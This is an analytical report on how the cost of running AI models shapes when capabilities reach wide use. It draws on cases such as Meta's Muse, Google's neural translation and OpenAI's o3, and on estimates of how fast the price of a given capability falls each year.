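Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, a few weeks after Grok Bot. Muse browses websites, sends emails, fills in forms, shops and books travel. 董 (2026) reported in *扎克伯格杀回来了，但Meta还没赢* that within about six weeks more than ten million people in the United States and Canada had set it up, and about a quarter of them used it every day. According to Forlini, its success convinced the AI industry that personal agents are the next step.

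Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts in October that Muse was expensive to run too. He planned to make it ten times more efficient within a year and highly profitable within several years, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). Meta launched Muse widely before reaching that efficiency. With quarterly revenue of $64.6 billion, mainly from advertising, it could treat the running cost as an investment, though its free cash flow for the quarter was negative $2.1 billion.

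字母榜's *Muse刚火，小扎就催它挣钱了* (2026) reports that Meta already sells a paid subscription to Muse and plans to charge a fee on purchases, which it expects merchants to pay. Shopping is the most popular use, and the average purchase is over $200. Purchases in the first week exceeded expectations by so much that Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe for a higher credit limit. Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's apps.

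A rough calculation shows why Meta needs the greater efficiency. If a quarter of ten million users each made one $200 purchase a month and merchants paid Meta 3%, the fees would come to $15 million a month, or $1.50 per user. If the quarter who use Muse daily each cost $49 a month, the GPT-6.1 Sol figure from the table, and the others cost nothing, the average cost would be about $12 per user, eight times the fees. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cut that to about $1.20, which the fees alone would just cover. The fee, the number of purchases and the use of OpenAI's prices for Meta's agent are all assumptions, and subscriptions would add income.

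### Sora

OpenAI had earlier limited Sora, its app for making and sharing short videos, after launching it. It released the app on 30 September 2025, at first by invitation, with a free daily allowance of videos. Video is expensive to generate because a model has to produce dozens of images for every second and keep them consistent. About a month later Bill Peebles, who led the project, said publicly that heavy use had made the app's economics unsustainable, and OpenAI began selling extra videos.

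OpenAI closed the Sora app in 2026. Outside estimates put its running cost at millions of dollars a day, but they depended on guesses about how many videos it made and what each one cost. Cost alone does not explain the closure, because OpenAI could have cut the free allowance further or charged for every video. Closing the app makes more sense if too few people would have paid enough to cover the cost, or if OpenAI had a more valuable use for the chips. Copyright disputes and fading interest may also have contributed. Sora shows that serving cost can limit a product after launch, but the evidence that cost was the deciding factor is weaker for Sora than for Grok Bot.

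## What the cases share and where they differ

ChatGPT Plus subscribers waited two months for OpenAI's agent, Dots, while Google Translate users waited two years for the kind of neural network that researchers had described in 2014. The table compares these two cases with eight others. The limit listed for each case is the serving limit that best fits the evidence, and the last column gives the best explanation of the delay other than running cost. "Unknown" marks a gap in the public evidence.

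| Capability | First shown | Wide release | Lag | Limit | Saving | Source of the saving | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better speech recognition, Google | 2013, inside Google | September 2015 | About 2 years | Chips | Unknown for speech | TPU, faster models | Models still improving |
| WaveNet voices, Google | September 2016 | October 2017 | 13 months | Latency | About 3,000-fold in speed | Distillation | Work on audio quality and integration |
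| Neural translation, Google | September 2014 | September 2016 (first language pair) | 2 years | Latency | 50-fold in waiting time | Algorithms, quantization, TPU | Poor accuracy until early 2016, small team |
| BERT ranking, Bing | October 2018 | April 2019 | 6 months | Cost and chips | About 40-fold per machine | GPUs, software; distillation added more | Ordinary development time |
| BERT ranking, Google | October 2018 | October 2019 (US, English) | 12 months | Chips | Unknown | Newer TPU | Testing, wish to keep control of ranking |
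| Generated search answers, Google | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | May 2024 (US) | 18 months | Cost and chips | 5-fold by April 2024 | Hardware and engineering, shares unknown | Fear of errors |
| o3's score on the ARC puzzles | December 2024 | December 2025 (paid) | 12 months | Cost | 390-fold in price, or 40 to 2,900 with other starting prices | Fewer tokens | OpenAI tuned the released o3 for conversation |
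| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Withdrawn from the API in July 2025 | None | Chips | None | None | A cheaper model did most of the same work |
| Claude Mythos class | April 2026 | June 2026 | 2 months | Cost, in a leaked draft | Unknown (price fell 60%) | Unknown | Safety, which has better support than cost |
| Dots | September 2026 | December 2026 | 2 months | Cost | About 7-fold on harder tasks | Smaller models, fewer tokens | OpenAI often starts with its dearest plans |

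Muse, Grok Bot and Sora are missing because their owners released them first and dealt with the cost later.

The savings cannot be compared because they were measured differently. The WaveNet figure is the speed of one chip, the translation figure is one user's wait, and the o3 figure is a ratio of prices. Only the figure for generated answers is clearly a company's own measure of what it spent per answer, and Google reported it as a percentage, without the amount.

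The lags seem to shrink from two years to two months partly because the counts start at different points. The count for translation starts with research papers, while the count for Dots starts with a product already on sale for $100 a month or more. If the count for personal agents started with the first research program that could operate a website, the lag would probably be several years.

### When waiting matters and when cost does

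Latency held back WaveNet and neural translation, and cost or chips held back most of the later products, but the cases don't show a simple shift from one constraint to the other. In the oldest case, from 2013, Jeff Dean worried about how many machines Google would need for speech recognition, not how long each user would wait. Latency still mattered in 2025, when Google Meet's engineers replaced their translation system largely because it took 10 to 20 seconds. Slow answers probably also helped to end the GPT-5 router for free users.

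The structure of the computation explains the cases better than their dates do. Two quantities matter:

waiting time ≥ longest chain of dependent steps × time per step,

cost = total number of steps × cost per step.

In the original WaveNet, each step had to wait for the one before it, so one second of speech took 24,000 steps in sequence, and extra chips could not shorten that sequence. When o3 made 1,024 attempts at a puzzle, it generated 57 million tokens in total, but each attempt was a sequence of about 56,000 tokens on average. OpenAI could run the attempts in parallel, so the main burden was cost, as it is when a search engine scores many pages with BERT.

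Agents run long chains of steps, but people do not wait while they work, so cost matters more than latency. In a voice conversation latency matters more, since even a cheap reply is useless if it arrives ten seconds late. We therefore expect that, in any year, latency will hold back products that answer a waiting user through a long chain of steps.

### Smaller versions

Companies often released a smaller version than the one that had impressed people. Bing ranked pages with three layers of BERT instead of 12, Google trained smaller models from MUM, and OpenAI sent some of Dots' work to models weaker than Astra.

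Developers did not always release a weaker model to reduce inference costs. The fast version of WaveNet sounded as good as the slow one, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved more ARC puzzles than the o3 preview with far fewer tokens. OpenAI sold GPT-4.5 to developers at full size and charged a high price. Claude Fable 5 was weaker than Mythos 5 in some areas because Anthropic had added safeguards, not to save computation.

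Companies usually cut the computation per answer and only sometimes the quality. When quality fell, measuring the lag to the first product with the same name makes it look too short. The table therefore counts the 12 months until a model matched the o3 preview's score, not the four months until a model called o3 was released. No outside test shows whether the lag for Dots needs the same correction.

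### Chips and distillation

Google's TPUs appear often in the table partly because half of the rows are Google's, including the three oldest. Other companies deployed their models without a chip of their own. Baidu launched neural translation 16 months before Google, and Bing ran BERT on GPUs that anyone could rent. Even at Google, WaveNet's speedup did not depend on the TPU.

Special hardware is one of several ways to reduce inference cost. In Microsoft's tests, rewriting the software alone made BERT run about nine times as fast on the older GPU, and moving to a newer GPU with lower precision made it another 24 times as fast. A company can combine such gains without owning its chips, though owning them lets it do so sooner.

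Distillation was decisive for WaveNet and important for BERT, but it had no known part in Google's first neural translator. For o3 and Dots, the known savings came from using fewer tokens and sending easy work to smaller models. OpenAI may have trained those smaller models by distillation, but it has not disclosed enough to tell.

### Methods that never became cheap

All these comparisons suffer from selection bias, because companies publicise the methods they managed to make affordable. Microsoft published its account of BERT to advertise a success. A method that stayed too expensive may appear only in a research paper or go unpublished.

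Suppose companies develop 100 methods, of which 40 are cheap from the start, 30 become cheap after two years and 30 never do. Somebody who collects stories about falling costs will find the middle 30 and conclude that cost always delays a method by two years, even though it did not delay 40 of them and permanently stopped 30. The numbers are invented, but they show that collecting cases this way exaggerates how often cost matters and leaves out the methods it affected most. The table therefore cannot show what share of AI methods cost holds back.

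The table is also biased toward short lags for recent cases, because a capability first shown in 2026 can appear with a completed lag only if that lag was under a year. Free users of Google's products are still waiting for Gemini 4 Argon, for example, so its lag is not yet known.

The Netflix Prize is the best-known example of a method that won a contest and never reached users. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its members' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. It measured accuracy by

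RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²),

where a lower number is better. Amatriain, in *Big & Personal*, a 2013 paper from inside Netflix, describes what the company did with the results. A team that won an interim prize after a year had spent more than 2,000 hours combining 107 algorithms, for an improvement of 8.43%. Netflix studied the two best algorithms. One had an RMSE of 0.8914 and the other 0.8990, and a simple blend of the two reached 0.88. The contest had used 100 million ratings and Netflix had more than 5 billion, so its engineers had to adapt both algorithms before putting them into service.

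The final winner, two years later, blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of its new methods and decided that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". Netflix was also less interested in predicting ratings, because it had moved to streaming and begun to use data on what people played and searched for.

Serving cost was therefore not the stated reason. Netflix could have computed many predictions in advance, and Amatriain wrote that such work faces almost no limit on computation, although its results go out of date. Running hundreds of models on 5 billion ratings would have cost something, and engineering effort can include making a method fast enough. But the paper gives no running cost for the winning blend, so the case is a better example of a company taking the few parts of a method that gave most of the benefit, as Bing did with BERT, than of a method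 that was too expensive to run.

Better examples of methods too expensive to release are running a 12-layer BERT on every Bing query in 2019 and making 1,024 attempts at each question for ChatGPT users. Both are on record only because somebody published a cheaper version or an unusual test.

### The argument that adoption is the real limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the cost of running AI has little to do with how fast it spreads. They distinguish four stages: the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, a person's or firm's decision to adopt a product, and the product's spread through society. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, and they expect the whole process to take decades.

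Reliability and safety are the first of these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods such as random forests were rare, and none used transformers. Cost cannot explain this, because a random forest runs on an ordinary computer for almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the difficulty of testing complex models. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Regulators also add requirements.

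Organisations also change slowly. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years, until owners rebuilt them around production lines and trained workers differently. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Even a critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's points about reliability and slow diffusion, but objects that they use these points to play down AI's impact.

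### What businesses reported in 2026

Surveys of businesses support part of this view. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that had used it rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau widened its question from producing goods or services to any business function, and the figure rose to about 18%. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged data published in October 2026 and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50.

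By then good language models cost little or nothing to use, so price alone cannot explain why most small firms did not use them. LendingTree's *Big Companies Are Racing Ahead on AI* (2026) analysed the reasons that firms with no plans to use AI gave to the Census Bureau between November 2025 and February 2026. Firms could choose more than one:

| Reason for not planning to use AI | Share of these firms |
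|---|---|
| It does not apply to the business | 61.6% |
| Lack of knowledge about what AI can do | 22.0% |
| Privacy concerns | 20.7% |
| Cost | 6.9% |
| Earlier use of AI did not meet expectations | 3.2% |
| Legal restrictions | 2.8% |

Smith, in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, reports nearly the same shares for that state.

The answers count against cost as an explanation, but also against two of Narayanan and Kapoor's, since few firms mentioned the law or disappointing results. In LendingTree's figures, AI use was higher in two heavily regulated industries, finance and insurance (33.9% of firms) and health care and social assistance (21.9%), than among all firms (19.8%). Firms in these industries may be using it for letters and marketing instead of diagnoses and loan decisions, which would fit the claim that safety slows the riskiest uses. Lack of knowledge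 fits the argument about organisations better.

The answer "Does not apply" is harder to interpret. A roofer may have no use for a chatbot but would want an agent that handled bookings and invoices, and such an agent was still expensive to run in 2026. The survey also weights tiny and large firms equally, and only about 10% of the businesses contacted for these questions responded, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

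Other surveys find much wider use. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product by September 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI. The samples and questions differ, so the share of firms using AI remains uncertain. But the executives used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. Bonney and colleagues also found that 57% of the US firms using AI did so in only one to three business functions, so limited use seems as common a problem as no use.

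### Running cost is only part of a firm's cost

Brookings' *The Last Mile Problem in AI* offers a way to connect the two views. A firm will want to replace workers on a task if an AI system can do it for less. The system's cost includes fitting it to the firm's work as well as running it, so the number of tasks a year at which it pays for itself is

tasks needed = yearly cost of setting up and maintaining the system ÷ (labour cost per task − inference cost per task).

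Suppose setup costs $20,000 a year and each task takes $5 of labour. If inference costs $4 a task, a firm needs 20,000 tasks a year to break even. At 10 cents it needs about 4,080, and at one cent about 4,010. The fall from $4 to 10 cents makes AI worthwhile for many more firms, but the next tenfold fall adds almost none. After that, only cheaper setup would lower the threshold much. A large firm reaches 4,000 tasks more easily than a small one, which may be one reason large firms use AI more.

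Many of the cases in the first table avoided this problem. Google changed the voice of its Assistant, the network behind Translate and the ranking of search results inside products that people already used, so nobody had to learn anything or reorganise their work. Only the provider's limits mattered, and running cost was a major one. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that language models have made translation programs easy to build. Hospitals, courts and factories, where their argument is strongest, do not appear in the table.

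Personal agents fit their argument less well than they would have expected. They described unreliability as a major barrier to useful agents, but more than ten million people set up Muse within about six weeks. However, a bad restaurant booking does much less harm than a missed case of sepsis, and people who set up an app do not necessarily rely on it.

Reasoning models fit it better, since hardly any free ChatGPT users chose one until OpenAI's router began choosing for them.

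## How fast the price of a given capability falls

Published prices for language models can be compared more systematically than the savings in the individual cases, because most developers post a price per million tokens and independent groups test the models on the same benchmarks. Even so, estimates of how much prices fall each year range from 7% to 900-fold, mainly because researchers hold different things constant.

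### The cheapest model that reaches a fixed score

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that at least matched a given well-known model's score on each of six benchmarks. GPT-4, for example, scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. In December 2024 Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, scored 53% and cost $0.12. Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4's score fell about 40-fold a year. Across all benchmarks and scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

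The highest rates come from short periods. GPT-4o cost $7.50 in May 2024, and seven months later Phi 4 matched its science score at $0.12, a 63-fold fall. Epoch AI's trend line through those months, extended to a full year, gives a fall of roughly 900-fold. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. It later wrote that these estimates were not ideal evidence, because they do not account for reasoning models and are probably unusually vulnerable to contamination (training a model on the test questions).

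Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, updated the work for Epoch AI by counting the full cost of answering a question rather than the price of a token. On five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, the cost of reaching a given score had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that this is four times the pace at which the cost of DNA sequencing fell and six times the pace for computing.

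*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats a widely shared example from the report, in which the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about $0.30 a question with an OpenAI reasoning model in January 2025 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna in mid-2026. That 725-fold fall in under 18 months is equivalent to about 80-fold a year, six times the report's average.

### Cost per solved task

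The price of a token is misleading when models use different numbers of tokens. A better measure for somebody with work to do is

cost per solved task = tokens per attempt × price per token ÷ share of attempts that succeed.

Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 2,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time. A solved task then costs $0.02 ÷ 0.4 = $0.05 on average. A newer model costs $2 per million tokens but reasons for 20,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, so a solved task costs $0.04 ÷ 0.8 = $0.05. The price per token has fallen fivefold, but the cost of a solved task has not changed. This calculation assumes that the user can recognise a failed attempt and try again, and it leaves out the cost of checking.

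Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, took the number of tokens into account by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer. They then estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025:

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
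| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software estimate is based on 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that the price did not fall. All three estimates cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Including every model lowers the estimated rates of decline to 3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold.

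Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates of price decline are lower than Epoch AI's 2025 estimates. They counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, left out the early market of 2023, and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The rate also depends on the score. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest band. A score that only the newest model can reach probably starts at a high price and is soon matched by cheaper models, whereas an easy score is already cheap.

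### Indexes for the whole market

Statistical agencies need one figure for price change across a market with hundreds of products. The simplest method is a matched-model index, which follows the price of each existing product and averages the changes. It works badly for AI because developers usually release a better model at a similar price instead of cutting the price of an old one.

A hedonic index deals with this by estimating what buyers pay for each quality of a product. For language models, the researcher fits an equation of this kind to all the prices on record:

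log(price) = week effect + *b* × log(capability) + terms for speed and other features.

The week effect shows how the price of a model with unchanged qualities moves over time. Suppose a model costs $10 and an equally good rival enters at $3, while the first model's price stays the same. A matched-model index does not change. A hedonic index falls, by almost 70% if nearly everyone switches to the rival and the researcher weights models by use.

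Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, applied both methods to OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly all major developers. Their hedonic index, weighted by use, fell 71% a year from February 2024 to October 2026. The prices of existing versions changed much less, falling 14% a year if every version counts equally and rising about 11% a year if heavily used versions count for more. The promotional launch prices of two popular models had gone up.

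Old models lose customers instead of getting cheaper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, but it lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. Anthropic never changed the older model's price.

The average price that OpenRouter's customers paid for a token fell by only 17% a year. If the price of a token of the same quality fell to 29% of its old level while the average price paid fell to 83%, customers were buying tokens that would have cost 2.9 times the average price a year earlier (0.83 ÷ 0.29). They used most of the saving to buy better models. These customers are mainly application developers who can switch models easily, so the figures may not hold for large companies with negotiated contracts.

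Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a slower decline in a larger set of posted prices from January 2025 to July 2026. The hedonic index fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), while matched-model indexes fell 7%. New models explained the whole difference between the two measures. Half of the hedonic index's total fall came in February and September 2025, two months when new models entered the data, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

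### Why the estimates disagree

Percentage falls can be converted to multiples so that the estimates share one unit. A fall of 71% a year leaves 29% of the price, so the price falls by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.29 = 3.4 each year.

| Estimate | What stays constant | Period | Times cheaper after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Benchmark score, by price per token | To early 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Roodman | Benchmark score, by cost per question | 2023 to 2026 | 13 |
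| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, by cost of running the test | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 12 |
| Zhang and colleagues, hedonic | A model's qualities, per token | February 2024 to October 2026 | 3.4 |
| Zhu, hedonic | A model's capability, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, average price paid | Nothing | February 2024 to October 2026 | 1.2 |
| Zhu, matched models | The model itself | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.1 |

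The benchmark estimates apply to a buyer who has a fixed task and always switches to the cheapest adequate model, while the hedonic indexes cover the whole range of models on sale, including many that are not the cheapest for any task. Weighting also affects the indexes. In a group of 56 models for which Zhu had usage data, the index fell much faster when heavily used models counted for more, which may be one reason Zhang and colleagues found a steeper decline.

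These differences do not explain the whole gap. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability, as Epoch AI had. For a level that only the top quarter of models had reached in January 2025, the price per token fell about 57% a year, or 2.3-fold, compared with Roodman's 13-fold fall in cost per question. Part of the remaining gap may arise because newer models reach the same score with fewer tokens, as GPT-5.2 did on FrontierMath. Zhu could not establish any fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task. But that calculation cannot refute Roodman's result, because it used token counts from a single measurement in summer 2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch AI's data that were the cheapest for their score.

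Contamination is a more serious problem because it affects every estimate that relies on benchmarks. Of the nine main benchmarks Zhu could test, six showed signs that newer models had an unfair advantage. Removing those six left the models' ranking almost unchanged but reduced the estimated price fall from 40% a year to 29%. Under a different treatment of measurement error, removing them reduced the estimate from 59% to 32%. Contaminated benchmarks can rank models correctly and still exaggerate how much better the new ones are, and a price index depends on the size of that difference.

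For a company deciding when it can afford to offer a particular capability, the most relevant measure is cost per task at a fixed score. According to the best estimates, this cost falls roughly 5-fold to 13-fold a year. The lower end is safer for planning because benchmark contamination can exaggerate the fall. ARC Prize's 390-fold figure for visual puzzles also measures cost per task at a fixed score, but its starting point was unusually wasteful.

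### The rising cost of the best performance

The cost of matching the best available model has risen while the cost of any fixed score has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which inference becomes ten times cheaper but a 1% improvement in performance takes 100 times more of it. With a starting cost of $10, the change looks like this:

| | Tokens needed | Price per million tokens | Total cost |
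|---|---|---|---|
| Record score, first year | 1 million | $10 | $10 |
| Same score, second year | 1 million | $1 | $1 |
| New record, second year | 100 million | $1 | $100 |

Matching the old record now costs a tenth of what it did when the record was set, and matching the new record costs ten times that original amount. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year on the three benchmarks they studied. The range is wide partly because each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models.

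Some apparent progress comes from higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, record scores improved 48% faster than scores adjusted for cost. The difference was only 12% on software problems and 14% on competition mathematics, perhaps because developers had improved these skills through reinforcement learning, which does not directly raise the cost of each answer.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, also found that the price of models costing less than $0.50 per million input tokens halved every 1.1 years, while the price of flagship models, those above $5, showed almost no trend. But Du sorted the models by price, so a flagship's successor that sells for $2 is not counted as a flagship, and prices in that group cannot fall below $5 however much the technology improves.

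A company can't wait for prices to fall and then give everybody its best model, because by then its best model will be a newer and more expensive one. It can give everybody last year's best model, or something close to it, which is roughly what Google and OpenAI do for their free users.

### What makes prices fall

Four causes reduce the price of a given capability: better chips, better algorithms, smaller models and thinner profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues separated them with the help of open-weight models. Any company with the hardware can sell access to such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The steps are:

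1. Measure how fast the price of a given score falls among open-weight models. This should reflect technical progress only.
2. Divide by the improvement in hardware, which an earlier estimate puts at 30% lower cost a year, or 1.4-fold. The remainder is progress in algorithms, including smaller models.
3. Divide the fall among all models by the fall among open-weight models. The result is the effect of shrinking margins.

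For the two benchmarks with enough open-weight models, this gives:

| Yearly improvement | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Algorithms and smaller models | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Product of the three | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

Technical progress was nearly the same on the two benchmarks, and almost all of the difference between them came from competition. This matters for forecasts because competition can shrink margins only to zero. These figures imply that technical progress alone makes a given score about 4.6 times cheaper each year. Google cut the cost of a generated search answer by 90% over 18 months, which is the same annual rate. This is one of the few figures that describe a company's cost rather than its price. The match is partly luck, since the uncertainty range for the open-weight estimates is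 about 2-fold to 11-fold. If the companies that host open-weight models also cut their margins, the method overstates the contribution of algorithms.

Smaller models are part of the algorithmic gain, but nobody has reliably isolated their share. In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues described two ways to reach a given score more cheaply. One is to use fewer active parameters, through distillation or mixtures of experts. DeepSeek's V3, for example, activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The other is to run each parameter at lower cost, through caching or speculative decoding. Developers have also made small models more capable. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less.

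The hardware figure may be too low for agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing could do about 1.8 times as much agent work. Du, by contrast, attributes none of the fall in cost to hardware and all of it to a residual, the part that the measured inputs do not explain. This is weak evidence that hardware did not matter, because a residual also includes any cut in profit margins.

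### Why price is a poor guide to cost

All the market-wide estimates use prices, which can be far above cost, but serving limits depend on what the provider spends. Du points out that DeepSeek priced its R1 reasoning model 96% below OpenAI's o1 and concludes that o1's price reflected market power. But R1 may have been much cheaper to run, so the comparison doesn't establish OpenAI's margin.

Subscribers often pay less than other customers for the same computing. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, estimate that subscriptions bring in 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can use more than 40% of its inference computing. At those shares, subscribers pay about a sixth as much per unit of computing. The researchers' firm, SemiAnalysis, found in June that a subscriber on a $200 monthly Claude plan could use $8,000 worth of tokens at API prices.

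TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026) reported that a subscriber who used up every allowance on the $200 plan would receive tokens worth $14,000 at API prices. The headline figure is the API price, not OpenAI's cost. If OpenAI's costs were about 15% of its prices, as DeepSeek's were in 2025, the tokens would cost it about $2,200, and it would break even if the average subscriber used about 9% of the allowance.

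AI companies have reasons to accept losses on heavy users. Megalaa and colleagues describe subsidised plans as marketing, and credit OpenAI's generous allowances with part of the recent growth of Codex, its programming tool. Competition also affects subscription fees. In June 2026 Google cut its cheapest AI plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month, and OpenAI was considering large cuts too, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). Companies that pay by the token don't get these subsidies, and Morales (2026), in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, reported that some were turning to Chinese and open-weight models to stretch their budgets.

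A subscription's real price can also change while the fee stays the same. Each plan has a usage allowance, and the provider decides how much of it each model and type of token uses up. Megalaa and colleagues reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had halved usage on its $200 plan, which in effect doubled the price for anyone who used the plan fully. The market-wide indexes would not have shown this change because they track API prices.

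A shortage of chips also causes price and cost to diverge. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year. Higher chip rents raise the cost of running a model, but developers seldom adjust their posted prices. On OpenRouter, the price of a model changed in only 3.5% of the weeks it was on sale. The cost of running a model can therefore rise for months before its price changes.

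## Whether efficiency gains give early warning of wide use

If the cost of a capability falls steadily after its first demonstration, people who track that cost might be able to predict when the capability will spread. Governments would most want this warning for dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, because defences take time to build.

Stated precisely, the claim is that after somebody demonstrates a capability at high cost, a large fall in that cost becomes public before the capability is widely available, and early enough for people to act. Two intervals matter:

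notice from the demonstration = date of wide availability − date of the first public demonstration,

notice from the gain = date of wide availability − date on which the fall in cost became public.

Efficiency gains give early warning of wide use only if people usually learn of them early enough for the warning to be useful. If a company reveals its savings on launch day, the only warning was the earlier demonstration of the capability.

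### Why the largest spenders get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how a capability passes from the richest developers to everybody else. Their model covers training. Money buys computing operations, and operations produce performance:

performance = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(investment)).

Here f<sub>h</sub> gives the number of operations a budget buys and improves as chips get cheaper, while f<sub>a</sub> gives the performance those operations achieve and improves with better algorithms. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

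Efficiency gains have an *access effect* and a *performance effect*. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that every actor gets better performance for the same money. If a capability appears once performance passes some threshold, the largest investors pass it first because they start closest to it. Companies with moderate budgets follow, and eventually individuals do too, but by then the largest investors have reached still higher performance.

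The model has no time scale, but the historical rates Pilz and colleagues cite allow a rough estimate of the delay. The computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and the computation needed for a given image-recognition result halved every nine months. Together these cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 each year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would then reach the same result 1.8 years after the leader, and one with a ten-thousandth would reach it a little over seven years after. Language models may improve at a different rate.

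Pilz and colleagues want governments to build defences during the "critical period", the time before a dangerous capability reaches malicious or irresponsible actors. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls this time an adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she separates policies aimed at the best models, which keep getting more expensive to build, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, which keeps getting cheaper. The ability to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed capability, so restricting it becomes harder every year.

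Leading developers lengthen the period before others match them when they raise their spending or keep better algorithms secret. The period shrinks when extra performance stops being useful, because smaller developers can then catch up. It ends at once if a developer publishes a model's parameters or somebody steals them.

### From training a model to running one

Both effects also apply to inference. The access effect appears as a fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. The performance effect appears when customers spend their savings on better models or more attempts per question, as OpenRouter marketplace customers did.

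Training and inference differ mainly in the size of the smallest purchase. A developer has to pay for a whole training run before getting anything, and GPT-4's reportedly cost up to $100 million, but someone who only wants answers can buy a single one. At $4,560 a puzzle, the o3 preview was far too expensive for a free service, but a bank, an intelligence agency or a criminal gang that needed ten answers could have afforded it. Cheaper inference therefore mostly changes how often people can use a capability, while cheaper training changes who can build it. A fall in serving cost should be a better guide to mass-market products than to rare, valuable uses.

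*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that distillation also weakens the link between training cost and access. A developer who starts from somebody else's model does not have to pay for the original training run, so estimates based only on training cost make the critical period look too long.

### A forecast from the rate of decline

If a task costs C now and the cost falls r-fold a year, it costs C ÷ r<sup>t</sup> after t years. Setting this equal to a target cost T gives

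t = log(C ÷ T) ÷ log(r).

For the o3 preview, C is $4,560. With a target of $1 a task, the formula gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in cost | Origin of the rate | Years until the task costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Zhu's index of posted prices | 15.9 |
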